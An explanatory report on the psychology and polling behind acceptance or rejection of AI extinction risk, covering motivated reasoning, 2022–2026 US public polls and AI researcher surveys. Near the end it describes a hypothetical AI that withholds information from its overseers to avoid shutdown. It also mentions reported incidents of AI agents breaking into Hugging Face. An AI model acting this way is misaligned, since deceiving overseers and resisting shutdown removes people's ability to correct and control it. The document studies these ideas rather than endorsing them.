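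In the researchers' version, 44 students at Cornell filled in a questionnaire that classed them as high or low in "emotional lability", meaning how strong and changeable their emotions were. They then had to test a claim that everyone of one type in a study of monks and rabbis had died early. For some students the claim was about their own type, and for others it was about the opposite type. Eleven of the 24 students whose own type supposedly died early chose the right cards, compared with two of the other 20. The students who had a reason to dislike the claim more often looked for the case that would refute it, which was what the puzzle required.

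A second experiment, which used an unpleasant stereotype instead of early death, gave a similar result. So a person who badly wants the argument that AI could cause human extinction to be wrong may be the first to notice any flaws in it.

### Fear

The simplest motive for rejecting the extinction claim is that it is horrible. If fear affects judgment directly, people should think an event less likely because they would hate it to happen. Hahn and Harris (2014) reviewed decades of research on the parallel idea that people think events more likely because they want them, and found little support for it. Well-controlled experiments have generally failed to find the effect. Researchers who studied predictions for the 2002 and 2006 football World Cups thought at first that they had found it, but their result seemed to come from where people had directed their attention. In several experiments,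 people instead judged bad outcomes more likely. One explanation is that underestimating a danger usually does more harm than overestimating it.

Hahn and Harris also point out that how bad an event is gives some evidence of how often it happens, since extremely bad and extremely good events are rarer than middling ones. Someone who knows only that an event would be terrible therefore has some reason to think it unlikely. A person who says that extinction is "too awful to happen" may be protecting herself from fear, or she may be making this inference clumsily. The inference is a reasonable starting point if she has heard no argument for the risk, but it is a poor reply to one.

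Lists of reasons why people underrate the danger from AI often include optimism bias, the tendency to think oneself less likely than others to suffer misfortunes such as cancer or divorce. But Hahn and Harris report that people show this bias only for rare misfortunes. They think themselves more at risk than others of common ones, which is odd if they simply want to see their future as rosy. More likely, people think too much about themselves when they compare themselves with others. The bias would also be hard to apply to extinction, because everyone would die and nobody could expect to fare better than others.

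Terror management theory offers a less direct explanation. It holds that people manage their fear of death by clinging to their worldview, so reminders of death should make them defend that view more fiercely. In one of its classic experiments, people wrote about either their own death or something harmless, then judged essays that praised or criticised the United States. In a project named Many Labs 4, 21 laboratories, some with advice from the original researchers, repeated this experiment with more than 2,000 participants. Overall, thinking about death made no detectable difference to how people judged the essays. Supporters of the theory disputed the analysis, and one failed replication doesn't refute every other experiment. But nobody can now assume that mentioning death makes people defensive, so it would be rash to explain the rejection of extinction warnings that way.

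None of these experiments was about AI, so the claim that fear makes people reject the extinction argument is an inference. The inference depends on fear changing how people search for evidence, as in the saliva test, because there is little sign that fear directly lowers their estimates of the risk.

### Money, loyalty and the wish not to act

*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a research review by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), includes money among the things that may start motivated reasoning. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company would lose a great deal if the world decided that the company was endangering everyone, so she may look for holes in the argument that it is. The review also reports the suggestion that such interests matter only insofar as they affect how people see themselves. If so, the engineer may care less about her shares than about thinking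 of herself as someone who builds useful things, and a founder who has long since sold his shares might resist the warning as strongly as she does.

The evidence about careers in AI is mostly anecdotal, and it is often about what people say rather than what they believe. Jeff Clune described worried researchers who kept quiet to protect their careers, but they still believed in the risk. Critics also attribute company heads' warnings to money, calling them a form of advertising. If we let money explain both the denials and the warnings, nothing anyone in the industry says could count against that explanation.

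Comparing employees with outsiders wouldn't settle the matter either. If employees were less worried, this might be because people who think AI is harmless are more willing to take the jobs. A better study would survey the same people before and after they join a company or receive shares.

People also risk losing friends and colleagues if they change their minds. Dan Kahan, a law professor who studies how people judge evidence on disputed issues, uses the term "identity-protective cognition" for people's tendency to assess evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with their group. This can make sense for the individual. If a man in a small town changes his mind about climate change, he won't affect the climate, but his friends may stop inviting him round.

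Being clever may not stop people from reasoning towards the conclusion they want. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan explains that people's goals can steer slow, careful analysis as well as gut reactions. Even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether it supports the conclusion they want. *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, by Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres, compares this kind of explanation with a rival, in which attitudes to science depend mainly on how much people know about it and how well they reason. If Kahan is right, skilled reasoners on opposite sides could end up further apart, whereas under the rival explanation they should move towards what scientists think. This would be hard to test on extinction risk, because scientists disagree about it.

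Identity-protective cognition also requires groups that have taken a position. Gun control sharply divides American parties, but Hutmacher and colleagues note that it is a much smaller political issue in many other countries. Polls can show whether AI risk has begun to divide people by party. Groups smaller than parties may matter more. For example, someone who has spent years exposing biased hiring software, and whose colleagues consider talk of extinction a distraction, might feel that taking it seriously would mean joining the other side. This is plausible but inferred from research on other subjects.

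Another motive is the wish to avoid having to act. Kunda mentions the psychologist Elliot Aronson's example of a smoker, who might talk himself out of believing that smoking is harmful because finding fault with the research is easier than giving up cigarettes. Similarly, a woman who comes to believe that AI may kill everyone might feel that she ought to change her job, give away money or join a protest. She could avoid all this by finding a flaw in the argument.

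She could also avoid it by agreeing with the argument and doing nothing, as Dana did in the example of the four measures. The smoker can't do that as comfortably, because every cigarette reminds him of the problem. Most people contribute little to the danger from AI, so they have less need to deny it. The motive to deny it should be stronger in people who build the systems or could vote to restrict them.

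The link from smokers to AI is again an inference, but an experiment could test it. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that anyone convinced by an argument for extinction risk will have to spend an hour writing to a politician, then give everyone that same argument. If that half found more faults in it, a likely reason would be that they wanted to avoid the hour of writing. Some might also lie and say the argument didn't convince them, so counting and checking the faults would be more reliable than asking participants to rate how convincing it was.

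### The same pattern without a motive

In the 1970s, according to Kunda, critics argued that every experiment on motivated reasoning had another explanation. People may draw a flattering conclusion because it seems more plausible given what they already believe, whether or not they want it to be true. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand have since raised the same objection to research on political reasoning. Democrats and Republicans start with different beliefs about the facts, so they can disagree about new evidence even if neither cares which party it helps.

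Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI would escape human control, and Sam thinks there is a 90% chance. Both read an article by an expert they have never heard of, who says it would. Each assumes beforehand that half of such experts are always right and that the other half might as well toss a coin.

Ruth imagines 100 such experts, 50 of them reliable and 50 who toss a coin. She gives an escape a 10% chance, so she expects five of the reliable experts and 25 of the coin-tossers to predict one. By her estimate, an expert who predicts an escape has a 5 in 30 chance of being reliable, or about 17%. Sam expects 45 of the reliable experts and 25 of the coin-tossers to predict an escape, so he puts the chance at about 64%. Ruth therefore judges the article unreliable and Sam judges it sound, even though neither has a motive for reaching that conclusion.

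The example also suggests what evidence of a motive might look like. Although Ruth distrusts the author, the article should raise her estimate of an escape from 10% to 25%. If it made her less worried than before, her low opinion of the author would not be enough to explain the change. Taber and Lodge did find that some of their students, especially the knowledgeable ones, held more extreme views after reading both sides. Even this isn't conclusive, because a reader might reasonably become less worried if she expected a much better argument and concluded that the weak one was the best available. Taber and Lodge themselves make a case that their students' behaviour may have been rational. A student whose opinion rests on years of reading has good reason to scrutinise a page that contradicts it.

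Prior beliefs could even explain the saliva test. Ditto and Lopez told some people that green was a good result and others that it was a bad one, but presumably almost everyone arrived feeling healthy. A bad result was therefore surprising as well as unwelcome, and it is sensible to spend longer checking a surprising result. The card experiment is harder to explain this way, because a 20-year-old has little evidence about whether people with her temperament die early. Still, Dawson and colleagues mention earlier studies in which merely suspecting that the rule was false helped people do somewhat better at the puzzle.

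Psychologists still haven't settled how to tell motivated reasoning from other processes, which Hutmacher and colleagues list as one of three basic questions that remain open 35 years after Kunda wrote about it. The opening examples in their review range from veganism to nanotechnology but don't include extinction from AI, which would be an especially hard case. According to Hahn and Harris, showing that people have a harmful bias requires showing that their judgments are wrong on average, in many different situations, and with harmful consequences. Researchers can check football predictions against the final score, but nobody knows the true probability of extinction from AI, so nobody can show that sceptics put it too low or that worried people put it too high.

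### Motives for believing

Everything said so far about people who reject the claim can also apply to people who accept it. Consider a programmer who earns well, enjoys her work and has the respect of her friends, but who may lack the feeling that her life matters on a cosmic scale. Then somebody tells her that humanity may die out unless people with a talent for mathematics and computing prevent it. If this is true, the kind of work she already enjoys would be the most important in history. She therefore has a strong motive to ask "Can I believe this?", and seeing Hinton and Bengio among the signatories allows her to answer yes.

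She may also gain friends and a career by sharing the belief, because people who worry about AI have their own forums, meetings, jobs and sources of funding. Within that circle, expressing doubt can hurt her socially, as expressing worry can elsewhere. Identity-protective cognition should then lead members to judge sceptical essays harshly. They may also hold on to the belief because it is flattering to be among the few who saw the danger coming, especially if nobody listened to them before. Those who research extinction risk or campaign against it have a financial motive too, since they would have to find other work if the risk turned out to be negligible.

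Even the wish to avoid effort can favour belief. Someone convinced that the world will end within ten years has an excuse not to save for a pension. But she presumably also wants to live, which gives her a motive for disbelief, so we can't work out what she believes by listing her motives.

The evidence for these motives is no better than for the others. It rests largely on what people notice in themselves, but according to Kunda, people don't notice when a wish is guiding their search for evidence. Someone who used to worry about AI may later decide that she only wanted to feel important. She may be right, but by then she has a new belief to protect, and blaming an old bias may be more comfortable than admitting that she misjudged an argument. The same caution applies to someone who used to laugh at the danger and now says that he was in denial. Researchers have mostly inferred the motives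 in both cases from general psychology and from people's own explanations.

### Whether a motive counts against a belief

Kahan warns in Discover that people who see motivated reasoning only in those who disagree with them can be engaged in it themselves. Even a correct diagnosis of motivated reasoning wouldn't tell us who is right about AI. Whether AI systems will seek power doesn't depend on the programmer's wish to matter or the engineer's wish to keep her shares valuable. The students in the card experiment who had an obvious motive for doubting the claim about early death tested it better than those who had none.

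A person's motive does matter when we have to take their word for something. Suppose Leah thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's new AI system is dangerous, and an executive assures her that it is safe. She thinks he would say this 95% of the time if it was safe and 90% of the time if it was dangerous. His assurance should lower her estimate only to about 19%. It is very weak evidence that the system is safe, but it isn't evidence that the system is dangerous, though people often treat statements by someone with money at stake that way. If he would otherwise have warned her that it was dangerous, a warning would have raised her estimate to 33%, because he so rarely gives one.

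If the executive gives reasons, Leah can check them herself, and his salary matters much less. But she should think about what he may have left out. Hahn and Harris quote a description of some apparent wishful thinking as "an unbiased evaluation of a biased body of evidence". A sceptic who reads only sceptics may weigh every argument fairly and still end up with a lopsided view, and so may a worried person who reads only the worried. Each could correct this by reading the other side, without examining her own motives.

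People can also reason more carefully when they are motivated to. In experiments that Kunda reviews, people relied less on first impressions when they expected to have to justify their judgements to others, and more when they had to hurry. Expecting to justify their judgements didn't always help, though. It helped only if people knew about it before they saw the evidence, and in one experiment it made them give more weight to irrelevant details.

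## What polls of the public show, 2022 to 2026

Most Americans don't reject the claim that AI could cause human extinction when pollsters ask about it. Depending on the question, between a quarter and two-fifths decline to call it a worry or a serious risk, and some of those people have presumably thought about it. But when pollsters ask what could wipe out humanity without mentioning AI, only a minority name it. Polls can therefore make the public look either very worried or barely interested.

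### Answers to direct questions

From 13 to 15 September 2026, the London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's summary that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day".

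That total combines people who are nearly sure of extinction with people who may think it quite unlikely. "Moderate" has no number attached, so someone who puts the risk at 5% could reasonably choose it. Without the moderate group, the share falls to 37%. The timing may also have raised the figures. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) points out that current and former Anthropic employees had just warned that AI could kill everyone, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown.

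Public First also asked about the company leaders who give such warnings. About half of respondents thought the leaders believed what they were saying, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products look powerful or important. This is the closest any of these polls comes to measuring whether people dismiss the claim because of who makes it, but the measure is rough, because a person can think an executive is advertising and still think the warning is correct.

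Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported a national survey that asked adults how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, for the widely reported total of 73%. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. It is easy to be concerned about something that "could potentially" happen, and humanity might survive a threat to its survival.

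The polling firm YouGov (2026) put the question more bluntly in a survey of 1,099 adult citizens from 31 March to 2 April, asking how concerned they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-five per cent were concerned (18% very and 27% somewhat), 38% were not very or not at all concerned, and 18% weren't sure.

About 8 points of the 28-point gap between 45% and 73% come from people who gave no view. Almost a fifth of YouGov's respondents said they weren't sure, whereas Quinnipiac's four answers cover 98% of its respondents. Without the people who gave no view, the totals are 54% for YouGov and 74% for Quinnipiac. The remaining 20 points could come from the softer wording, from the pollsters' different ways of finding people, or from people changing their minds between April and September. We can't tell from these two polls how much each contributed,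 or whether opinion changed at all.

YouGov's respondents had also answered many other questions about AI before the one about extinction, including how concerned they were about deepfakes, surveillance, lost jobs and other harms. 63% were very concerned about deepfakes. Answering these questions may have put respondents in a worried mood, or made extinction seem remote by comparison.

A slightly earlier survey shows that people's answers can be only loosely connected to what they believe. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were concerned. This was slightly lower than the figure for AI, but it should have been clearly higher, because AI is a technology and so are nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. Perhaps the word "technology" makes people think of phones and televisions, and they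 answer with those in mind.

The meaning of the 73% figure also depends on what respondents picture. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September, similarly found that most people worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, but even more worried about people using it to harm others. So a respondent concerned about human survival may be imagining a terrorist with a new pathogen, and may never have considered the argument that a machine could take control.

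### Answers without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory, which studies public awareness of such dangers, uses a question that doesn't mention AI. It asks people to list three events they believe could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, with the most probable first. It counts a person as aware if AI, "robots" or "computers" appears anywhere on the list, but doesn't count "technology".

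Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the results of five surveys. The share of respondents aware of the risk was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026. The Observatory recruits about 300 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. It says that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that the 34% isn't very meaningful by itself, though it is confident that the share has risen.

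With 300 people in each survey, chance alone could move a figure of 34% by about five points either way. The rise since December 2025 could therefore be anywhere from about 3 to 17 points, but it is unlikely to be zero. These estimates assume that the participants resemble a random sample of Americans. But people who answer online surveys for money may spend more time around AI than other Americans do, and their habits may have changed faster.

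An open question measures which risks come to mind, not how likely a person thinks extinction is. Suppose Maria gives nuclear war a 10% chance of ending humanity this century, a pandemic 8%, climate change 6% and AI 5%. She lists the first three, so the Observatory counts her as unaware. Her brother gives AI a one-in-a-million chance, but he writes "robots" because he can't think of another third event, so the Observatory counts him as aware.

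A direct question would pick up Maria's concern, but it can also make people look concerned about something they had never thought about. Some of them form an opinion on the spot, and others may choose "somewhat concerned" as a safe answer. Neither kind of question identifies people who dismiss the claim. Two-thirds of the Observatory's August participants didn't name AI, but many of them may not have thought of it, which is different from dismissing the claim.

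Showing people a list that includes AI doesn't always raise the share who name it, either. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) gave 1,128 adult citizens a list of possible causes of human extinction and let them choose up to three as the most likely. Only 16% chose robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic and 22% for a meteor or asteroid. Four months later, 24% of the Observatory's participants named AI without seeing it on any list.

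The list reminded people of AI but also of ten other options, and they could choose only three. Someone could therefore choose asteroids, which they would not have thought of without the list, instead of AI. The Observatory's 100-year limit also makes asteroids a weaker choice, and its participants came from a different source. YouGov found much the same in several Western countries, where 9% to 16% of those asked chose AI and 53% to 65% chose nuclear war.

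Some of the 3% of Americans who chose a zombie apocalypse were surely joking, so small percentages can mislead. Nobody knows how many of those who chose AI were joking too. This matters more for the Observatory's first figure, 7%, which represents only about 21 people, than for its latest figure.

People who think AI is likely to cause human extinction rarely rank AI among their top political issues. The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026 for *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, so roughly 2% thought it likely and included AI. Most of the 6% must therefore have chosen AI for some other reason, such as jobs.

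The magazine's headline goes too far in saying that these voters don't care. They could name only two issues, so a voter who can't pay his rent may name prices and housing and still be troubled by AI. But it is hard to believe that he expects everyone to die soon. By "likely" he may mean that extinction will happen sometime in the next thousand years, or he may be expressing a general dislike of AI.

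Many real voters seem to resemble Dana, who put the risk at 10% but didn't name AI among the country's problems. Support for regulation is poor evidence that someone believes the extinction claim, because people can want rules for other reasons, such as fraud, jobs or children's safety. Otto, who posted the December 2025 results for the Observatory, thought a majority was still unlikely to back regulation aimed specifically at extinction. In Quinnipiac's September poll, however, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In a message test by the research firm Engagious (2026), respondents supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes.

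### Why some people disagreed in 2023

The first survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the CAIS statement and 26% disagreed. To learn why people disagree, it then recruited 1,101 new American participants through Prolific and asked them for their view of the statement and a brief explanation in their own words.

In this second group, 342 people disagreed. One researcher sorted their explanations by theme, and another checked the sorting. An explanation could fall under several themes. The shares below come from Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*.

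| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities | 36% | Climate change or nuclear war is more urgent |
| Not extinction | 23.4% | AI won't cause extinction, often with no reason given |
| Not yet | 21.6% | Today's AI is too weak to be dangerous |
| Control | 8.8% | People program AI and can regulate it |
| Benefits | 8.8% | AI will do more good than harm |
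| Not capable | 5.0% | AI has no consciousness or emotions |
| Science fiction | 2.9% | Worried people have seen too many films |
| Not physical | 0.6% | AI has no body |

The science-fiction answers are the clearest cases of quick dismissal. One person thought the worriers "watch a little too many sci fi movies", which comments on where the idea comes from but doesn't address the argument. Only about ten people answered this way, so if the absurdity heuristic is the main reason people reject the claim, very few of them say so.

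Most people in the largest group didn't reject the claim. Many objected to the CAIS sentence's comparison of AI with nuclear war and pandemics, and some accepted that AI was dangerous. They might have agreed with a different sentence. Younger participants gave this kind of reason more often than older ones (43.3% versus 27.8%), perhaps because many of the younger ones were thinking of climate change.

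The "not yet" answers are harder to classify. One person couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take down a text message reliably, and concluded that dangerous AI wasn't close. This person was judging from familiar experience, much like the flood-plain residents who expect nothing worse than the last flood. Another remembered writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed. This person had evidently thought about the subject, and had a small record of failed warnings to go on. Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people moved straight from "AI can't do this now" to "we needn't worry now". That conclusion requires another premise, such as that there will be time to respond later, but people seldom spell out their premises in a two-line survey answer.

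Some of those who relied on human control questioned a specific step in the argument. One admitted to not fully understanding AI and asked why nobody could just shut down the computer it ran on. This is a short version of the last checkpoint that Richards and colleagues describe. Others wrote that AI does only what people program it to do, which poorly describes systems that learn from data. People who thought that AI must have emotions before it could be dangerous were also questioning a specific step. All of these respondents gave a reason, though probably a mistaken one, so their answers are closer to considered rejection than the science-fiction answers are, but they may not have thought about the question for long.

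Many of the "not extinction" answers say only that AI won't cause extinction, so we can't tell how much thought the person had given the subject. If we count all of these answers and the science-fiction ones as quick dismissal, they make up about 26% of those who disagreed, or 8% of the whole sample. The true share could be lower, because some of these people also gave a reason. It could also be higher, because Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know why they disagree and may make up a reason afterwards. For example, someone who found the statement ridiculous could easily write "climate change is more urgent" because it sounds more sensible.

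The survey also dates from 2023. Several of the "not yet" answers described AI as only able to rewrite information or unable to make its own decisions, and people who gave those reasons have had cause to reconsider since AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Rethink Priorities didn't intend the results to represent the whole country and didn't weight them. The people who disagreed were 33.6 years old on average.

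### Rising concern and a new political divide

According to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*, few pollsters have repeated the same question about AI for long. One exception is the Pew Research Center, which since 2021 has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The question isn't about extinction, but the answers show when the general mood changed. These are the percentages who were more concerned than excited, from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026). Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

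| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 |

Overall concern rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, with increases among both Democrats and Republicans. It has barely changed since then, because rising concern among Democrats has offset falling concern among Republicans. The changes were largest among liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points.

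In 2023, YouGov found that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. YouGov has since repeated the question, and by 2026 the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives, according to its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

The 19-point rise in liberals' concern about extinction is almost the same as the 18-point rise that Pew found in liberal Democrats' concern about AI in daily life. Liberals may therefore have turned against AI in general and become more concerned about extinction as a result, even if few of them had come across the argument for extinction or changed their minds about it. This explanation fits conservatives less well. They became noticeably less concerned about AI in daily life but no less concerned about extinction, so for them at least the two questions measure different things.

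How divided Americans look by party also depends on how strong an answer the pollster counts. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters, and 17% of each group thought it almost certain. CBS News found that views on AI didn't closely follow party. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a poll taken from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

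AI doesn't yet divide the parties the way gun control does. Many Republicans worry about extinction, and in 2023 Republicans were more concerned than Democrats on Pew's question.

### Possible causes

The obvious explanation for the first rise is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Within months, ordinary people were talking to a machine that wrote fluent English. Pew's big increase fits this explanation well because it occurred in both parties. The Observatory's increase from 7% to 12% between December 2022 and April 2023 also fits, but the Observatory began asking only after ChatGPT's release, so it has no earlier figure for comparison. The open letter calling for a pause, which many newspapers covered, was also published in those months.

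It is less clear that expert warnings had an effect. The Observatory surveyed people a month before CAIS published its statement at the end of May 2023, and again the following April. The share who named AI rose from 12% to 15%, which could easily be chance. If the statement led many more Americans to think of AI as a cause of extinction, either most of them had stopped thinking of it within a year or the increase was too small to detect with 300 people. The statement may still have changed how people answer direct questions.

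Warnings may also affect some listeners more than others. Engagious told people they should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, were warning of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. That could help explain why only the liberals in YouGov's surveys have become more worried. But prominent people were already giving such warnings in 2023, when liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned, so something else must have changed to make liberals more receptive.

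Two things could explain these changes without anyone having thought about extinction. The first is which party holds power. All of the Democrats' rise since 2023 came after Pew's 2024 survey, and half of the Republicans' fall came between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, which were taken before and after Trump returned to the White House. Trump promotes AI and plays down the danger, so Democrats may have come to see it as his project. The second is worry about jobs. The share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the Republican figure hardly moved. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways.

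In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and several companies disclosed other failures of control. The Observatory suspects that this "rogue AI summer", as it calls it, helped push its figure from 24% to 34%, along with faster progress in AI and heavy media coverage. Before that summer, Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, had argued that opinion could shift quickly once a theoretical danger became real. He compared the issue to abortion. Polls had long shown that overturning Roe v. Wade would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court overturned it.

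The dates only partly support this explanation. More than half of the time between the Observatory's last two surveys had passed before July. Pew interviewed its respondents from 22 to 28 June (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026), so the break-in did not cause the Democrats' rise to 56%. Earlier polls suggest that general unease was fairly steady before the summer. In March 2025, 47% of Americans told YouGov (2025) they were concerned about advances in AI, and the figure was the same in April 2026.

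Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after the summer. In March 2026, 55% of the 1,397 adults it surveyed by phone thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, as Birnbaum reported in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (2026). In late September the figure was 53%. The share rose sharply in the year before the incidents but not in the six months that included them. The question is about daily life, though, which weakens this as evidence that the incidents had no effect. The break-in could make someone fear for humanity without making them expect AI to harm them day to day.

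Opinion may also be shifting outside the United States. In September 2026, after a week of warnings about AI, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. If worry is growing in Britain too, American party politics can't be the whole explanation. But British newspapers reported the same incidents and warnings, so comparing the two countries doesn't help separate the effect of the incidents from the effect of the warnings.

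A series of polls can't separate these causes, because everyone in the country lived through ChatGPT, the warnings and the incidents, which leaves no control group that missed one of them. Suppose 24% of people name AI in December and 34% name it in August. The incidents may have added all ten points. They may have added six, and fears about jobs the other four. Or they may have added 14, while the share fell by four points because some people grew tired of the subject.

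The causes also lead to one another. Quinnipiac introduced its September results by mentioning "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", and a person who heard such a warning learned about the incident and the expert's alarm at the same time. Asking people what changed their minds wouldn't settle which cause mattered, because they may not know.

More frequent polls would help a little. If the Observatory had asked its question every week, a jump in the week after the break-in would have been fairly good evidence that the break-in caused it. With two surveys eight months apart, the Observatory can't be sure that the rise has sped up. The figure grew by 10 points in those eight months, compared with 9 points in the 20 months before, but each survey had 300 people, so the difference in pace could be chance.

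Pollsters usually question new people each time, so they can measure only the net change. If the share who name AI rises from 24% to 34%, perhaps 10% of people started naming it, or perhaps 30% started and 20% stopped. To find out, pollsters need a panel, a group of people they interview more than once. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) used one for a survey on AI, interviewing 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,241 of them again in June and July. With a panel like this, pollsters could count how many of the people who call the extinction claim ridiculous in the first interview take it seriously in the second.

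## What surveys and interviews of AI researchers show

The typical AI researcher in recent surveys gives a 5% or 10% chance to extinction or a similarly severe loss of control, even though researchers are better placed than most people to find a real fault in the argument for extinction. Some have found faults, but many don't know the argument's basic terms, so a researcher who dismisses it may have examined it no more closely than anyone else.

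### Researchers' estimates

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that she has led the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023, 2,778 researchers took part. Kestin and Soares report that 1,321 of them answered the general question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, giving a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

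AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. This time the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

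People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can double from 5% to 10% without a big change in opinion. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. If a couple of dozen of them had written 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%. The mean rose by only two points. The two rounds also reached different sets of people, so the figures could have risen without anyone changing their mind.

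Researchers' forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive have changed much more. AI Impacts asks for the year by which there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. But when the 2024 survey asked about automating every occupation, which sounds nearly the same, the answer was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys. Since different wording can move a date by 56 years, the 10% estimate is unlikely to be very exact either.

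Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 didn't respond, so their views are unknown. The same review suggests that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. These researchers may still worry about extinction, since anyone who expects very powerful AI has more reason to fear it. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

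Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts, and those who agreed were mainly people who had views they wanted to share, so the interviews don't show how common such views are.

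All the AI Impacts answers predate the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers afterwards, from 1 to 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% found it not at all plausible.

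According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, just over four in ten of the 103 respondents gave an AI catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance. That is no higher than the 51% in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, so there is no sign that the incidents caused a surge of alarm among researchers. But the two surveys asked different questions, and in a sample this small, chance alone could move a figure by about ten points. Many respondents were also thinking of something other than a machine takeover, since 38% chose malicious use of AI as the main danger of the next ten years.

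### How researchers answered the argument in conversation

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, talked to 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, an online index to the material, Gates found 92 of them by randomly selecting papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. Gates later said the invitation asked about the benefits and risks of AI but didn't mention AI safety, which should have kept people with strong views on safety from volunteering in unusual numbers. But few people replied, and Gates thinks those who did were friendlier than average.

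Gates illustrated the argument with an imagined AI system that runs a company. Its owner tells it to maximise profit, but without exploiting people or running out of money. Engineers find it hard to turn such wishes into mathematical targets, so a highly intelligent system might not do exactly what they intended, which could be dangerous.

In the second part, the system notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. It has no survival instinct, but it can pursue its target better if it stays on. So when people want a one-page memo before approving a plan, it leaves out some information. Gates asked whether intelligent systems would have an incentive to avoid shutdown in ways like this, and whether that was dangerous.

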